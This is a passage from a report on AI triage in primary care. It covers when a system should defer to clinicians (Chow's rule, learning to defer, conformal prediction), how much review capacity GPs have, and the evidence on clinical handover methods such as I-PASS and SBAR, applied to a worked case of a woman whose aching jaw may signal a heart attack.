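A low risk estimate can have the same problem. In an earlier example, the jaw-ache message alone implied a 1% risk, for which the rule recommends self-care. Learning that the patient had diabetes raised the risk to 10%, for which it recommends a review. The system can't tell from the 1% figure alone that one more fact could raise it tenfold, so before accepting a low estimate it has to consider which answers could change the recommendation.

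Choosing good questions is difficult, though. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a study in which prompting a model to gather more history lowered its diagnostic accuracy by up to 11.3%. They also cite a randomised study of 13,917 people in which systems that conducted a structured interview before diagnosing did better than systems that let the user lead.

A system that always asks the most informative next question can still do badly when no single answer would change its decision. For example, a patient's triage outcome might change only if she is both over 60 and diabetic. A system that judges each question separately would then ask about neither. Using a fixed set of questions for each dangerous condition avoids this problem, provided the patient answers them. If she stops replying, the practice should treat the missing answers as a reason for review.

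### From Chow's rule to learning to defer

Computer scientists have studied when a program should refuse to answer since at least 1970, when C. K. Chow published what is now called Chow's rule. The rule assigns a penalty of 1 to every wrong answer and a penalty of c to every refusal, so a program choosing between "yes" and "no" should refuse when its chance of being wrong exceeds c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with c = 0.2. The program answers "yes" when the probability that "yes" is correct is above 80%, answers "no" when it is below 20%, and refuses in between.

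With those limits, a triage system would advise self-care for a patient with a 15% risk of an emergency, because Chow's basic rule treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If missing an emergency is treated as worse than a false alarm, the range for refusal moves down, to between 1.7% and 24% in the example above. Chow also assumed that the program's probabilities are correct. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues later showed that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are badly wrong, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes.

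A fixed penalty for refusal also doesn't reflect how well the person taking over would handle the case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced it with the loss that the human decision-maker would incur on that case, and called the method learning to defer. They give the example of a model that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would have it pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. The authors prove that their method reduces to using a fixed penalty when the human's loss is the same on every case.

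This is a reason to defer more often when the GP can see something the system can't, such as the diabetes in the woman's record. But Madras and colleagues tested their method with simulated decision-makers, so a developer would need real data on how GPs handle such messages. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) later showed how to train the model and its deferral rule together from a sample of an expert's decisions, and proved that this training aims at the best combined result.

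Health services usually can't retrain an AI product they have bought. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a small add-on that researchers at Google and DeepMind designed for this situation. CoDoC learns from the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis in each past case. For each score, it estimates whether the AI or the clinician is more likely to be right, and it defers to the clinician when the clinician is.

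They tested it on mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK, of whom 414 had confirmed breast cancer. Two readers normally examine each mammogram there, with a third opinion if necessary. The preprint reports that CoDoC matched this process on cancers found while reducing false positives by 25% and the clinicians' workload by 66%. (The specificities it lists, 96.1% for the readers and 96.9% with CoDoC, imply a reduction in false positives nearer 20%.)

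CoDoC was less successful with chest X-rays for tuberculosis. It improved on three of five commercial AI systems, and the researchers showed that no deferral strategy using confidence scores could have significantly improved the other two. A triage system's confidence scores might be just as unhelpful for deciding when to escalate.

Triage would also be a harder setting for CoDoC. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) describes the research as purely theoretical because it used historic data and took place outside real clinical settings. Those data included biopsy results and years of follow-up. A practice seldom learns what happened to patients it directed to a pharmacy, so it lacks the confirmed outcomes that CoDoC needs.

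### Deferral in recent systems

Some recent medical systems defer to another program. *L2D-Clinical* (2026) describes a text classifier that passes difficult cases to GPT-5. The classifier needs labelled local data to learn which cases to pass on, and a practice installing triage software for the first time would not have any.

In *ConfTriage* (Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads written descriptions of lung nodules and judges whether they are malignant. It decided 76.5% of cases, and the rest went to an image-analysis model. The language model defers when its estimated probability of malignancy falls in a range around 50%, which has the same fault as Chow's range when missing a cancer is worse than a false alarm. If the range ran from 20% to 80%, a nodule with a 15% chance of being malignant would not be sent to the second model.

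Islam and colleagues also prove that the extra loss from imperfect deferral is limited by the average calibration error. This limit is useful, but an average can hide large errors on rare conditions. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites research by Lechuga Lopez and colleagues in which such errors made abstention harmful for under-represented conditions, even though the overall calibration error looked small.

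The number of deferrals is also a poor measure of safety. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians more often declined to judge answers as the questions got harder, while the two models that agreed best with the physicians never declined. According to the study, the frequency of abstention doesn't show whether the abstentions catch likely errors. A system that deferred a random 10% of cases would catch only about 10% of its mistakes, so buyers should ask what share of a system's mistakes is among the cases it defers.

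A vague answer can amount to an unintended deferral. A clinician who reviewed free-text triage answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues thought it right to hold off in one case, because the illness needed time to show itself. Two language models had classified the answer in another case as advice to get care within 24 to 48 hours, but the clinician judged it an inappropriate deferral because the patient needed a definite urgent recommendation. Advice to "speak to a doctor" should therefore always include a time limit.

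### What a conformal guarantee covers

A practice could defer every case whose conformal set contains more than one disposition to a clinician, but the 90% guarantee described earlier is an average over patients, so the woman's own set may not have a 90% chance of being right. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that exact guarantees for an individual are impossible without assumptions about how the data are distributed. Patients with her combination of age, symptoms and diabetes could get the wrong set far more often than one time in ten.

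Prediction sets can also meet a target overall but miss it for some groups. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) describes a hypothetical skin clinic where 95% of patients are white and 5% are black. The sets could include the correct diagnosis for 92% of the white patients and 62% of the black patients and still meet the 90% target. In the paper's experiment with seven skin conditions, the sets met the overall target, but they included the correct diagnosis more often than the target for harmless moles and less often for melanomas.

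Separate cut-offs for each group have drawbacks besides the number of cases they need. Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* that such cut-offs can require sensitive personal data, and that protecting the hardest group can enlarge the prediction sets for everyone. In their tests, their proposed method reduced the gaps between groups while keeping the sets about as small as those of existing methods, or smaller.

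The guarantee also doesn't cover the cases a practice would most like to automate, where the set contains a single answer. Suppose two systems each assess whether 1,000 patients have an emergency. One gives 800 correct single answers, 100 wrong single answers and 100 sets containing both answers. The other gives 900 sets containing both answers and 100 single answers, all wrong. Both systems meet the 90% target, but a practice that acted on the second system's single answers would be wrong every time.

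Real systems seldom behave that badly, but many often leave cases undecided. In *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026), the prediction sets came close to the 90% coverage target, but 72.7% of them contained both outcomes. If a triage service deferred the same share of 1,000 daily requests, its clinicians would have 727 cases to read each day.

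Mehrtens and colleagues recommend a different tool, in which the developer sets a confidence cut-off so that, with high probability, the accepted answers reach a chosen accuracy. This guarantee covers the patients whom no clinician will see, so it is closer to what a practice needs. To be useful in triage, the guarantee should limit missed emergencies rather than errors of all kinds.

Both guarantees depend on future patients resembling past ones. When Mehrtens and colleagues trained a model on tissue images from three clinics and used it at two others, the conformal guarantee failed. Recalibrating with 1,000 images from the new clinics restored it. The guarantee can also fail when some conditions become more or less common, so a triage service that calibrates its system in summer may need to recalibrate it in flu season.

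### Triggers that don't need a probability

A confident error passes every test based on the system's own estimate. Fixed triggers can catch some of these errors because they send a case onwards whatever the estimate is. Since the law imposes few such triggers, manufacturers and practices mostly have to write their own, which might look like this:

| Trigger | Example | Why the probability may not help | Response |
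|---|---|---|---|
| Red flag | A headache that peaked within seconds | Reassuring details may have outweighed it | Emergency advice or immediate review, as the rule specifies |
| Patient's request | "I'd rather talk to someone" | She may know or fear something she hasn't typed | A clinician, without asking her to justify it |
| Contradictory answers | She reports no long-term conditions but takes metformin, a diabetes drug | The model may have accepted the wrong answer | One clarifying question, then review |
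| Failed output | A blank reply, or a disposition that doesn't exist | The system produced no usable estimate | Review, and never self-care by default |
| Repeat contact | A second message about the same nausea within two days | The model may treat each message as new | Review by someone who can see both messages |

Failed outputs are easy to overlook because evaluations often leave them out. When Zhou and Li tested language models on messages from the public, up to 2.7% of a model's outputs contained no valid triage level. They excluded these outputs from the models' safety scores, but passed them to a human in their simulated service. At 2.7%, a service with 1,000 requests a day would have 27 failures a day, and if the software silently dropped them, those patients would be left waiting without a reply.

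A practice can use expected loss to help decide whether a red-flag rule is worth having. Suppose a rule about jaw pain in people over 50 picks out 40 patients whom the system would have sent to self-care, and two of them have an emergency. Their average risk is 5%, well above the 1.7% at which review becomes worthwhile. Even if the system gave each of them a risk of 1%, the practice can ignore that figure once it has counted the outcomes of patients who met the rule.

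The patient's request needs no such test, because a service that tells her she can reach a person should keep its word.

### Ninety-six cases a day

A GP who spends eight hours only reviewing cases, at five minutes each, can review 96. If the practice group receives 1,000 requests a day, that is 9.6% of them. At the three minutes per case assumed in an earlier example, the GP could review 16%.

Even a well-calibrated system can exceed this capacity. The one in the earlier example gave 100 of its 1,000 patients a 20% risk, and the rule for immediate review would send all of them to the GP. That is four too many, even before adding red flags, requests and random checks. Deferring whenever two models disagree would need far more staff. At the rates Zhou and Li found, it would mean 320 to 427 reviews a day, enough work for three or four full-time GPs and another for part of the day.

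When there are not enough reviews for every patient, they should go to the patients for whom a review saves the most. In the example, the saving is greatest at a risk of about 5%, where an immediate review saves 2.8 units compared with the best alternative. At 20% it saves only 0.6, because going straight to hospital is nearly as good. A service that gave its 96 reviews to the patients with the highest risk would use them on people who should already be on their way to hospital. Within the queue, though, the GP should start with the patients at highest risk, since they have the most to lose by waiting.

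This solution moves work from the practice to the emergency department. If the practice sends all 100 patients with a 20% risk to hospital, 80 go needlessly. A GP would have sent 26 of the 100, including eight needlessly, and missed two emergencies. The practice saves more than eight hours of GP time, but the emergency department sees 74 more patients. A cost of 5 for each needless referral may be far too low when that department is full, so practices should consult the hospital before choosing the figure.

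Daily totals also hide the morning rush. Suppose 40 deferred cases arrive between 8am and 9am. The GP clears 12 of them in that hour, so a patient who joins the back of the queue at 9am will wait two hours and 20 minutes, even if the day's total stays below 96.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, worked out how a deferral rule should respond to such a backlog. In their model, each deferral carries a penalty for the expert's time and another for the delay to later cases, so the best cut-off changes with the length of the queue. They tested their method on mathematics and medical exam questions. Allowing for the queue made no difference when the experts could keep up, but it was essential for keeping the overall penalty low when they fell behind.

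In this model, the system cannot defer once the queue is full and has to give the language model's answer. That would be dangerous in triage, because the system could recommend self-care to a patient it had just classed as too risky to leave unreviewed. The model also assumes that experts are always right, that all wrong answers are equally bad and that waiting is equally harmful for everyone. None of these assumptions holds when some patients in the queue are having heart attacks and others have colds.

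A better default, when the queue is full, is to send the more worrying cases to urgent care and give the others clear advice on when to ring 999. In the triage example, if the queue grows until waiting does more than 59% as much harm to an emergency patient as missing her emergency altogether, review is no longer the best option at any level of risk. The practice must then choose between self-care and emergency referral, and should refer patients above 4.8%. A service that raises its cut-off every morning is understaffed, so it should also alert someone with the authority to bring in another clinician whenever the queue is full.

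A practice also needs to review some cases to find out whether its system is reliable. Saketos and colleagues point out that a service learns the right answer only for cases it defers. If early results overstate the system's accuracy, the service stops deferring similar cases and never discovers the error. Their method therefore assumes the system is less accurate than the data so far suggest, until enough reviews show otherwise. Random checks on patients sent to self-care would serve the same purpose, and the practice should set aside part of the GP's 96 cases for them.

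### Too many alarms

Because a missed emergency can do so much harm, the rule sends a GP many patients who turn out to be fine. If the 96 cases have an average risk of 5%, about five are emergencies. At a risk of 2%, the GP would read 49 non-emergency messages for every emergency. Clinicians who get too many false alarms may start to take alarms less seriously, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Sivanathan and colleagues list it among the harms of over-triage, along with crowded emergency departments and chains of unnecessary tests.

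Alarm fatigue would undermine the calculation, which assumes that the GP misses 10% of emergencies however many cases arrive. If a tired GP missed 40%, immediate review would be best only when the chance of an emergency was between about 2.5% and 7.9%. Lowering the cut-off to catch a few more emergencies could lead the GP to miss others already in the queue.

The wording of the alert could also matter. *OmniMed-Jev* cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who were told that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians working without a model. An alert that reads only "system uncertain" may therefore be worse than forwarding the case without comment.

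Practices can limit the number of alarms by counting how many emergencies each trigger finds. If a red-flag rule has led to 600 reviews and found two emergencies, the patients it flags have about a 0.3% risk of an emergency, far below the 1.7% at which review is worthwhile. The practice could narrow the rule, for example by having the system ask one more question before it calls the GP.

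## What studies of handover between clinicians show

When a triage system escalates the case of the woman with the aching jaw, her message joins a clinician's queue, but no clinician is responsible for her yet. Hospitals face a similar problem when doctors change shifts. Most research on how to solve it comes from hospital wards, although a few studies follow patients who phone from home.

### Information, responsibility and confirmation

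A handover transfers information about a patient and responsibility for their care, and it is complete once the receiver confirms accepting both. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review of safety practices for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, quotes a definition that includes information, authority and responsibility but not confirmation. Without confirmation, a nurse who has sent a patient's details to a GP can't tell whether to keep watching the patient.

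Any of these parts can fail while the others succeed. Suppose a nurse has read the woman's message and wants a GP to take over. The GP might agree to ring her without hearing about her diabetes. Or the GP might hear every detail and repeat it back correctly, while each of them assumes the other will ring her. Or the nurse might send a complete message that names the GP as responsible, but the GP is on a home visit and doesn't open it until the evening. A list of handover failures from ProAssurance, an American malpractice insurer, includes receivers who don't know they have a new patient.

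Escalation is only the decision that a case needs more urgency or someone with more authority, and a handover may not follow. A referral asks another clinician to assess or treat the patient, and the referrer usually stays responsible until that clinician accepts. Signposting tells the patient where to go. If the app sends the woman to a pharmacy, the pharmacist isn't expecting her and won't notice if she never arrives. A service that counted all referrals and signposting as handovers would overestimate how many patients clinicians had taken on.

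### The 80% claim

Papers on handover often begin by stating that 80% of serious medical errors involve miscommunication when one caregiver hands a patient to another. The figure seems to come from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and Healthcare Innovation's *Joint Commission Center for Transforming Healthcare Tackles Miscommunication Among Caregivers* gives it as an estimate. In August 2009 the Commission's Center for Transforming Healthcare began a handover project with ten hospitals and health systems. The participating hospitals did measure their own handovers, and initially found that 37% were defective, according to KFF Health News' *Joint Commission: Medical Errors In Hospitals Tied To 'Handoffs' Of Patients*.

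In January 2011 the project's leader, Klaus Nether, said that the Joint Commission's database of sentinel events, the most serious events that hospitals report to it, validated the 80% figure. According to *Tackling hand-off communications* (2011), his reason was that the database lists communication breakdowns among the leading causes. This doesn't validate the figure, because a leading cause need not contribute to 80% of events, and communication includes much more than handover.

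The claim grew stronger as people repeated it. A Joint Commission release in Quality Digest's *Overcoming Miscommunication Among Caregivers* (2012) still called the figure an estimate. In 2022, *SBAR Method for Improving Well-Being in the Internal Medicine Unit* applied it to all adverse events and to any lack of communication between professionals. By 2024, *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* described ineffective handovers as "responsible for" 80% of serious errors.

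Clapper and Ching (2020), in *Debunking the myth that the majority of medical errors are attributed to communication*, traced a similar distortion. A Joint Commission presentation appeared to show that staff communication caused nearly 70% of medical errors. When they contacted its author, she explained that 70% of the errors *due to communication* involved staff communication. Readers could easily make the same mistake with the Joint Commission's *Reducing Handoff Communication Failures and Inequities in Healthcare* (2024), which estimates that 67% of communication errors relate to handovers.

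Clapper and Ching also reviewed 42 studies of medical error and found that miscommunication was the dominant cause in only four. This is good evidence against the idea that research has shown that miscommunication causes most errors. It doesn't provide a better figure for handover, because they counted studies rather than errors and attributed some failed handovers to poor judgement or memory instead of miscommunication.

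Malpractice claims offer a rough comparison. Patient Safety Solutions' *Communication Failures and Malpractice* (2022) describes an analysis in which 49% of claims involved a communication failure, and 40% of those failures involved a failed handover. This suggests that failed handovers played a part in about one claim in five. Most medical errors never lead to a claim, so the share among serious errors could be higher or lower, but this analysis does not support the 80% figure.

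### How I-PASS works

I-PASS is a method for handing over patients at the end of a shift. Amy Starmer of Boston Children's Hospital and her colleagues developed it for doctors in training. A nurse could use its five steps to hand the woman over to a GP by phone:

| Step | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | The giver says how worrying the case is | "This is urgent. It could be her heart." |
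| Patient summary | The giver outlines the history and current state | "She's 61 and has diabetes. She's had nausea, tiredness and an aching jaw since this morning. She thinks it's her stomach." |
| Action list | The giver says what the receiver needs to do | "Please ring her now and decide whether she needs an ambulance." |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | The giver says what could go wrong and what to do then | "She's alone at home. If she doesn't answer, send an ambulance anyway." |
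| Synthesis by receiver | The receiver sums up the case and the plan | "Possible heart attack, diabetic, home alone. I'm ringing her now, and I'll send an ambulance if she doesn't pick up." |

The GP's summary lets the nurse correct any misunderstanding. It also makes clear that the GP has accepted the job, which a read receipt would not.

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) tested the method in nine paediatric training programmes in the United States and Canada. Each hospital collected data for six months, spent six months introducing I-PASS, then collected data again for six months at the same time of year. Research nurses searched records and staff reports for possible errors. Two physicians then classified each incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the change. They agreed on 70% of incidents (a kappa of 0.47), so classifying errors took a good deal of judgement.

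Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, in which an error harmed the patient, fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. The spoken handovers took almost no longer than before, at 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4 before the change.

The five headings were only one part of what the hospitals introduced. Their doctors also attended a two-hour workshop and practised handovers for another hour. Senior doctors watched them at work and gave feedback, and a poster campaign reminded staff of the method. The researchers say they can't tell which of these elements mattered most. The study didn't test what happens when a practice only puts the five headings on a form.

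### What a before-and-after comparison can show

The 2014 study had no control group of hospitals that carried on as usual over the same months. Other changes during that time could therefore explain the fall, as with the phone queue at Wealden Ridge.

Some of the results make I-PASS a more plausible explanation. The study compared the same seasons before and after, which rules out a difference between winter and summer illnesses. The rate of non-preventable adverse events hardly changed (3.0 per 100 admissions before and 2.8 after), as one would expect if the patients were similar and staff reported problems as diligently as before. The content of handovers also improved over the same period.

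Handovers improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. Two of the other three recorded slightly more errors afterwards, though chance could account for that. One hospital started with an unusually high rate and cut it from 54.0 to 29.8 errors per 100 admissions. Without that hospital, the overall fall would have been about 17% instead of 23%. Errors in taking histories and examining patients fell from 43 to zero, which seems more than better handovers could achieve alone. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't prove I-PASS caused the improvement, although they think it probably did.

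A randomised trial can deal with this problem even if every hospital wants the new method. In a stepped-wedge trial, hospitals or wards adopt the method in random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. AHRQ found two randomised trials of I-PASS, both stepped-wedge trials in intensive care. Neither found a statistically significant effect on patient outcomes. Many of the outcomes, such as length of stay and preventable deaths, would probably change little even if handovers improved a lot, so these trials don't show that I-PASS fails. But the evidence in its favour still comes mainly from before-and-after studies.

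### Later results for I-PASS

The largest of these studies covered 32 hospitals between 2015 and 2017. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, reported that harm from poor handovers fell by 47%. Major harm fell from 1.7 to 0.9 events per doctor per year, and minor harm from 17.5 to 9.3. The share of spoken handovers that usually or always included all five elements rose from 20% to 66%.

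The fall in harm is less convincing than the 2014 results because it comes from surveys. Each month the researchers asked trainee doctors how many of their patients had come to harm because of a problematic handover. The doctors knew their hospital had introduced a programme to improve handovers, which could have made them less likely to blame a handover when something went wrong. The response rate was 58.6%, according to ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022). The hospitals had also applied to take part, and the organisers chose 32 of the 80 applicants partly for the strength of their teams and institutional support.

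Six of the researchers hold equity in a company that trains hospitals in handover. They report that they designed the study before anyone had thought of the company, and that statisticians unconnected to it analysed the data. These precautions guard against bias in the analysis, but not in the survey answers.

Outside the developers' own studies, handovers have improved more clearly than patients' health. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (2022), Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues examined 705 written handovers and found that eight of nine quality measures were still better after 18 months. Readmissions and complications such as urinary tract infections didn't change significantly. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit* (2026), an audit at a Sudanese teaching hospital, also found that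 doctors included more of the I-PASS elements after training.

AHRQ rates the evidence that I-PASS reduces errors and harm as moderately certain. Its reviewers first rated the evidence low because of the study designs, then raised the rating partly because similar methods have helped in aviation and the theory behind them is strong. Raising it for that reason was generous, because success in aviation makes I-PASS worth trying on a ward but isn't evidence of what happened to patients there. AHRQ also notes that almost all the evidence of better patient outcomes comes from the developers, and that independent studies with stronger designs more often found no benefit. I-PASS clearly improves what doctors tell each other and probably prevents some errors, but the 23% estimate is uncertain.

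### SBAR and its evidence

SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation) is shorter and suits a phone call from a nurse to a doctor. The nurse might say, "I'm calling about a woman with nausea and an aching jaw. She's 61 and diabetic. I think it could be her heart. I'd like you to ring her now." The basic version doesn't require the doctor to repeat anything back, so the nurse has to ask whether the doctor will make the call.

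Many studies of SBAR measure how staff rate their communication. *Interventions to improve team effectiveness within health care* includes a table of such studies, which lists better teamwork, communication and nursing satisfaction in a paediatric emergency department, and mixed results for nurses' satisfaction in nursing homes. These outcomes matter because a nurse who feels confident ringing a doctor may do so earlier, but staff can become more satisfied with their communication without patients faring any better.

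For patient outcomes, AHRQ relies mainly on a 2018 review by Müller and colleagues. Five of its studies found significantly better outcomes after staff began using SBAR, and four more reported improvements without showing that they were statistically significant. Most were before-and-after studies, and they measured different outcomes, including falls and deaths. AHRQ agrees with the reviewers that the evidence is low quality.

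Part of the difficulty is that staff don't always use SBAR as intended. AHRQ also describes a 2021 review by Lo and colleagues of how closely clinicians followed the method. The review found large improvements only in classroom studies, and small to moderate ones in clinical settings. Ten studies in the review measured clinical outcomes, but none also checked whether staff followed SBAR or communicated more clearly. If patients did no better, those studies couldn't show whether SBAR had failed or staff hadn't used it.

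In a German randomised trial, doctors on seven intensive care wards had a tablet with an extended SBAR checklist that added reading back and a discussion of risk. At other times the tablet showed a checklist of mostly administrative items, such as insurance status, so that having a device and a list couldn't explain any difference. Among 1,038 admissions, there was no significant difference in deaths, length of stay or readmission to intensive care, but patients had better organ failure scores in their first 24 hours under the SBAR checklist. That could be a real benefit, though it was one favourable result out of four, and the trial's authors call it a pilot study.

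### From NHS 111 call handlers to clinicians

These hospital studies mostly concern two doctors on the same ward, handing over at the end of a shift. In triage, a patient moves to another service because of what she needs, and the receiving clinician may never have heard of her. AHRQ's review of I-PASS and SBAR was designed to cover only handovers within a unit, so its conclusions may not apply to triage.

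NHS 111 is a closer match. Call handlers without medical training work through its question tree and pass about half of their callers to an urgent care service, where a clinician, usually a nurse, typically rings back and assesses the patient again. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care telephone triage in England* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) covers 98,946 calls that went through both stages at three services in north-west England. It links the calls to hospital records for the 24 hours after the clinician's assessment.

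| | Call handlers | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Patients rated as needing care within two hours | 70,428 | 19,984 |
| Share of those patients who went to an emergency department | 20.8% | 46.0% |
| Share of all emergency department attenders rated as needing care within six hours | 93.5% | 80.4% |
| Share of the sickest arrivals rated as needing care within one hour | 52.5% | 23.2% |

The clinicians were much better at recognising who didn't need urgent care, which spares hospitals many unnecessary visits. But they also lowered the urgency of some patients who turned out to be very ill. The last row covers the 3,003 patients whom emergency departments rated as needing immediate or very urgent care. Call handlers had put more than half of them in the most urgent group, compared with fewer than a quarter for clinicians.

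Sexton and colleagues classify 1.7% of all calls as potential under-triage by the clinician. Most callers never went to hospital, so that figure, like overall accuracy, makes the risk look small. Among the 3,003 sickest patients who arrived at hospital, clinicians had rated 493 (16.4%) as able to wait more than six hours.

Some of those ratings may have been right when the clinician made them. A feverish child can get much worse in a few hours, and a parent who then goes to hospital may be following the clinician's advice. The table's comparison probably favours the clinicians in one respect, because they spoke to the patient last. If they told someone to go to hospital and the person went, the visit counted as a correct prediction. Much of the data comes from the Covid-19 pandemic, when demand and advice were unusual.

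Which clinician took the call mattered more than almost anything about the patient. After allowing for symptoms, age and time of day, the odds that a clinician had given a low rating to someone who was then admitted were about 16 times as high at the upper end of the range of clinicians as at the lower end. They were 5.6 times as high at one service as at another. The odds were also higher for calls under five minutes and calls after midnight. The safety of a promised call back from a clinician can therefore vary widely, depending on who calls and how long they spend.

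### How well clinicians triage by phone

Passing a call to a more highly qualified person doesn't guarantee a safer decision. In *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage* (Graversen, Christensen and colleagues, 2020), 24 physicians assessed 1,294 recorded calls to two Danish out-of-hours services. GPs under-triaged 7.3% of callers to a clinically relevant degree, compared with 3.7% for nurses who used decision software, but the nurses over-triaged more often. The two groups worked in different services, and the study can't separate the nurses' skill from the effect of their software.

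*Quality of clinical aspects of call handling at Dutch out of hours centres* (2008) found worse problems. Trained actors posing as patients phoned 17 centres without the staff realising. Staff asked on average 21% of the questions that the agreed standard required, reached the right outcome in 58% of calls and underestimated the urgency in 41%. The cases were of low or moderate urgency, and the article notes that telephone staff respond very accurately to highly urgent ones. That may be true of a caller with crushing chest pain, but it may not be true of the woman with the aching jaw, whose case sounds moderately urgent at most.

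The way patients describe their symptoms can also mislead the call handler. *Under-triage in telephone consultation is related to non-normative symptom description and interpersonal communication* examined calls to Copenhagen's out-of-hours service and, as its title indicates, linked under-triage to descriptions that didn't fit the usual pattern. If a patient wrongly blames a stomach upset and the call handler writes that down, the handover passes her mistake to the next clinician along with her symptoms.

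### Patients who wait between two services

If the woman's breathing gets worse while she waits for a call back, the service won't know unless she rings again. If the clinician rings and she doesn't answer, she might be in the shower or have collapsed, so the service needs a rule for what to do next. Sexton and colleagues follow patients from the clinician's assessment onwards, so a patient who deteriorated before the call back would appear in their results only as someone with a more serious illness.

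Ambulance crews face a different kind of delay. When an emergency department is full, a crew may have to wait outside with the patient until hospital staff can take over. The crew has the information and remains responsible, and only the hospital's acceptance is missing. The crew watches the patient during the wait but can't provide everything a hospital can, so the patient may still come to harm. The wait also endangers other people, because the crew can't answer the next 999 call.

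A service can more easily lose a patient on a call-back list because nobody is watching her. Something similar happened inside a hospital in the *Darnley* case, where the receptionist's misleading estimate, the queue and the man's own decision to go home all contributed. AHRQ quotes Robertson and colleagues as explaining that such cases are hard to count because handover failures usually contribute to a cascade of problems rather than causing harm alone. An investigation may therefore record the late diagnosis and overlook the hours when no clinician had accepted the patient.

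## Handing a patient from an AI system to a clinician

When a nurse asks a GP to take over a patient, the nurse stays responsible for the patient until the GP accepts. If the GP doesn't pick up, the nurse tries someone else, and if the GP has a question later, the nurse can answer it. An AI triage system can send the GP the same information, but it can't be responsible for the patient during the wait, and it often can't answer questions afterwards.

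### What carries over from human handover

Software could follow most of I-PASS. It can put the urgency first, list what the GP has to do and set out what should happen if the plan fails. It also has some advantages over a nurse, because it keeps a timed record of everything the woman typed and can alert a second GP when the first doesn't respond.

If no GP accepts the case, a named clinician has to decide what happens next and answer for that decision if it is wrong. This clinician has the role that the nurse has in a human handover.

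A GP can ask a triage nurse "Did she sound breathless?" and get an answer based on what the nurse heard. A fixed question tree can provide only the answers it recorded. A language model will produce a reply, but it may include a plausible detail that the patient never gave. The GP needs to see the full transcript and, if that doesn't settle the question, has to ask the patient.

The last step of I-PASS, in which the receiver sums up the case, also works differently when no colleague is listening for mistakes. The GP could instead sum up the case to the woman on the phone: "You've felt sick since this morning, your jaw aches and you have diabetes. Is that right?" She can correct an error about her symptoms, though she may not know which of them matter.

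### A model handover

Suppose she sends her message at 9.04 and the system rates it as a stomach upset. A fixed rule about jaw pain in people over 50 overrides the rating. The system asks a few more questions, checks her record and sends this to the practice's GPs at 9.10:

| Part | What the GP would read |
|---|---|
| Urgency and reason | Urgent: possible heart attack. Woman of 61 with diabetes, nausea, tiredness and an aching jaw. |
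| Act by | Ring her by 9.20. If she misses two calls, send an ambulance to the address she confirmed at 9.06. |
| Her own words | "Felt sick and tired since this morning and my jaw aches. Think it's my stomach." |
| Red flags present | Jaw pain in a patient over 50. Diabetes (from her record; she did not mention it). |
| Red flags absent | She answered "no" to chest pain and to breathlessness. |
| Asked but not answered | Whether she is sweating. |
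| Not asked | Whether the ache gets worse when she walks. Whether anyone is with her. |
| System's doubt | First rating was "stomach upset"; the jaw-pain rule overrode it. No pulse, blood pressure or heart tracing. |
| Advice already given | At 9.09: ring 999 at once for chest pain, breathlessness or faintness. She has not confirmed reading this. |
| Responsible until a GP accepts | Dr Evans, duty doctor. |

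The times are invented, and a service might reasonably send her an ambulance without waiting for a GP. A language model could also have written this:

"A 61-year-old woman with diabetes reports nausea and fatigue since this morning, consistent with a stomach upset. She denies chest pain and breathlessness. She has received advice on when to seek emergency care."

This summary is shorter and reads well, but it leaves out the jaw ache. Without it, her "no" to chest pain looks reassuring, and the GP couldn't tell from the text that a symptom is missing. The summary also makes her guess about her stomach look like a clinical finding. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* warns of the same error, in which a patient says "I think this is anxiety" and the summary reads "Symptoms caused by anxiety". It adds that a patient's approval of a summary doesn't show that every detail is right.

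The row for questions not asked matters because a GP may take silence about a symptom to mean that the patient doesn't have it. In *Evaluating the use of red flags by online symptom checkers*, the checkers asked about 36.9% of the relevant red flags in written cases, compared with 71.8% for primary care physicians. (The physicians could read the whole case first, which helped them choose their questions.)

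A language model told to write a handover may not ask the patient for the facts that belong in it. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that chatbots told to prepare a summary for the patient to read to a clinician did so in 10 of 12 tests. The paper also describes six conversations about vomiting in which the patient revealed medical facts only when asked. Her diabetes came up in one of the three ordinary conversations and in none of the three with the handover instruction. This is a very small sample, but it shows that a model can follow the instruction and still miss the decisive fact.

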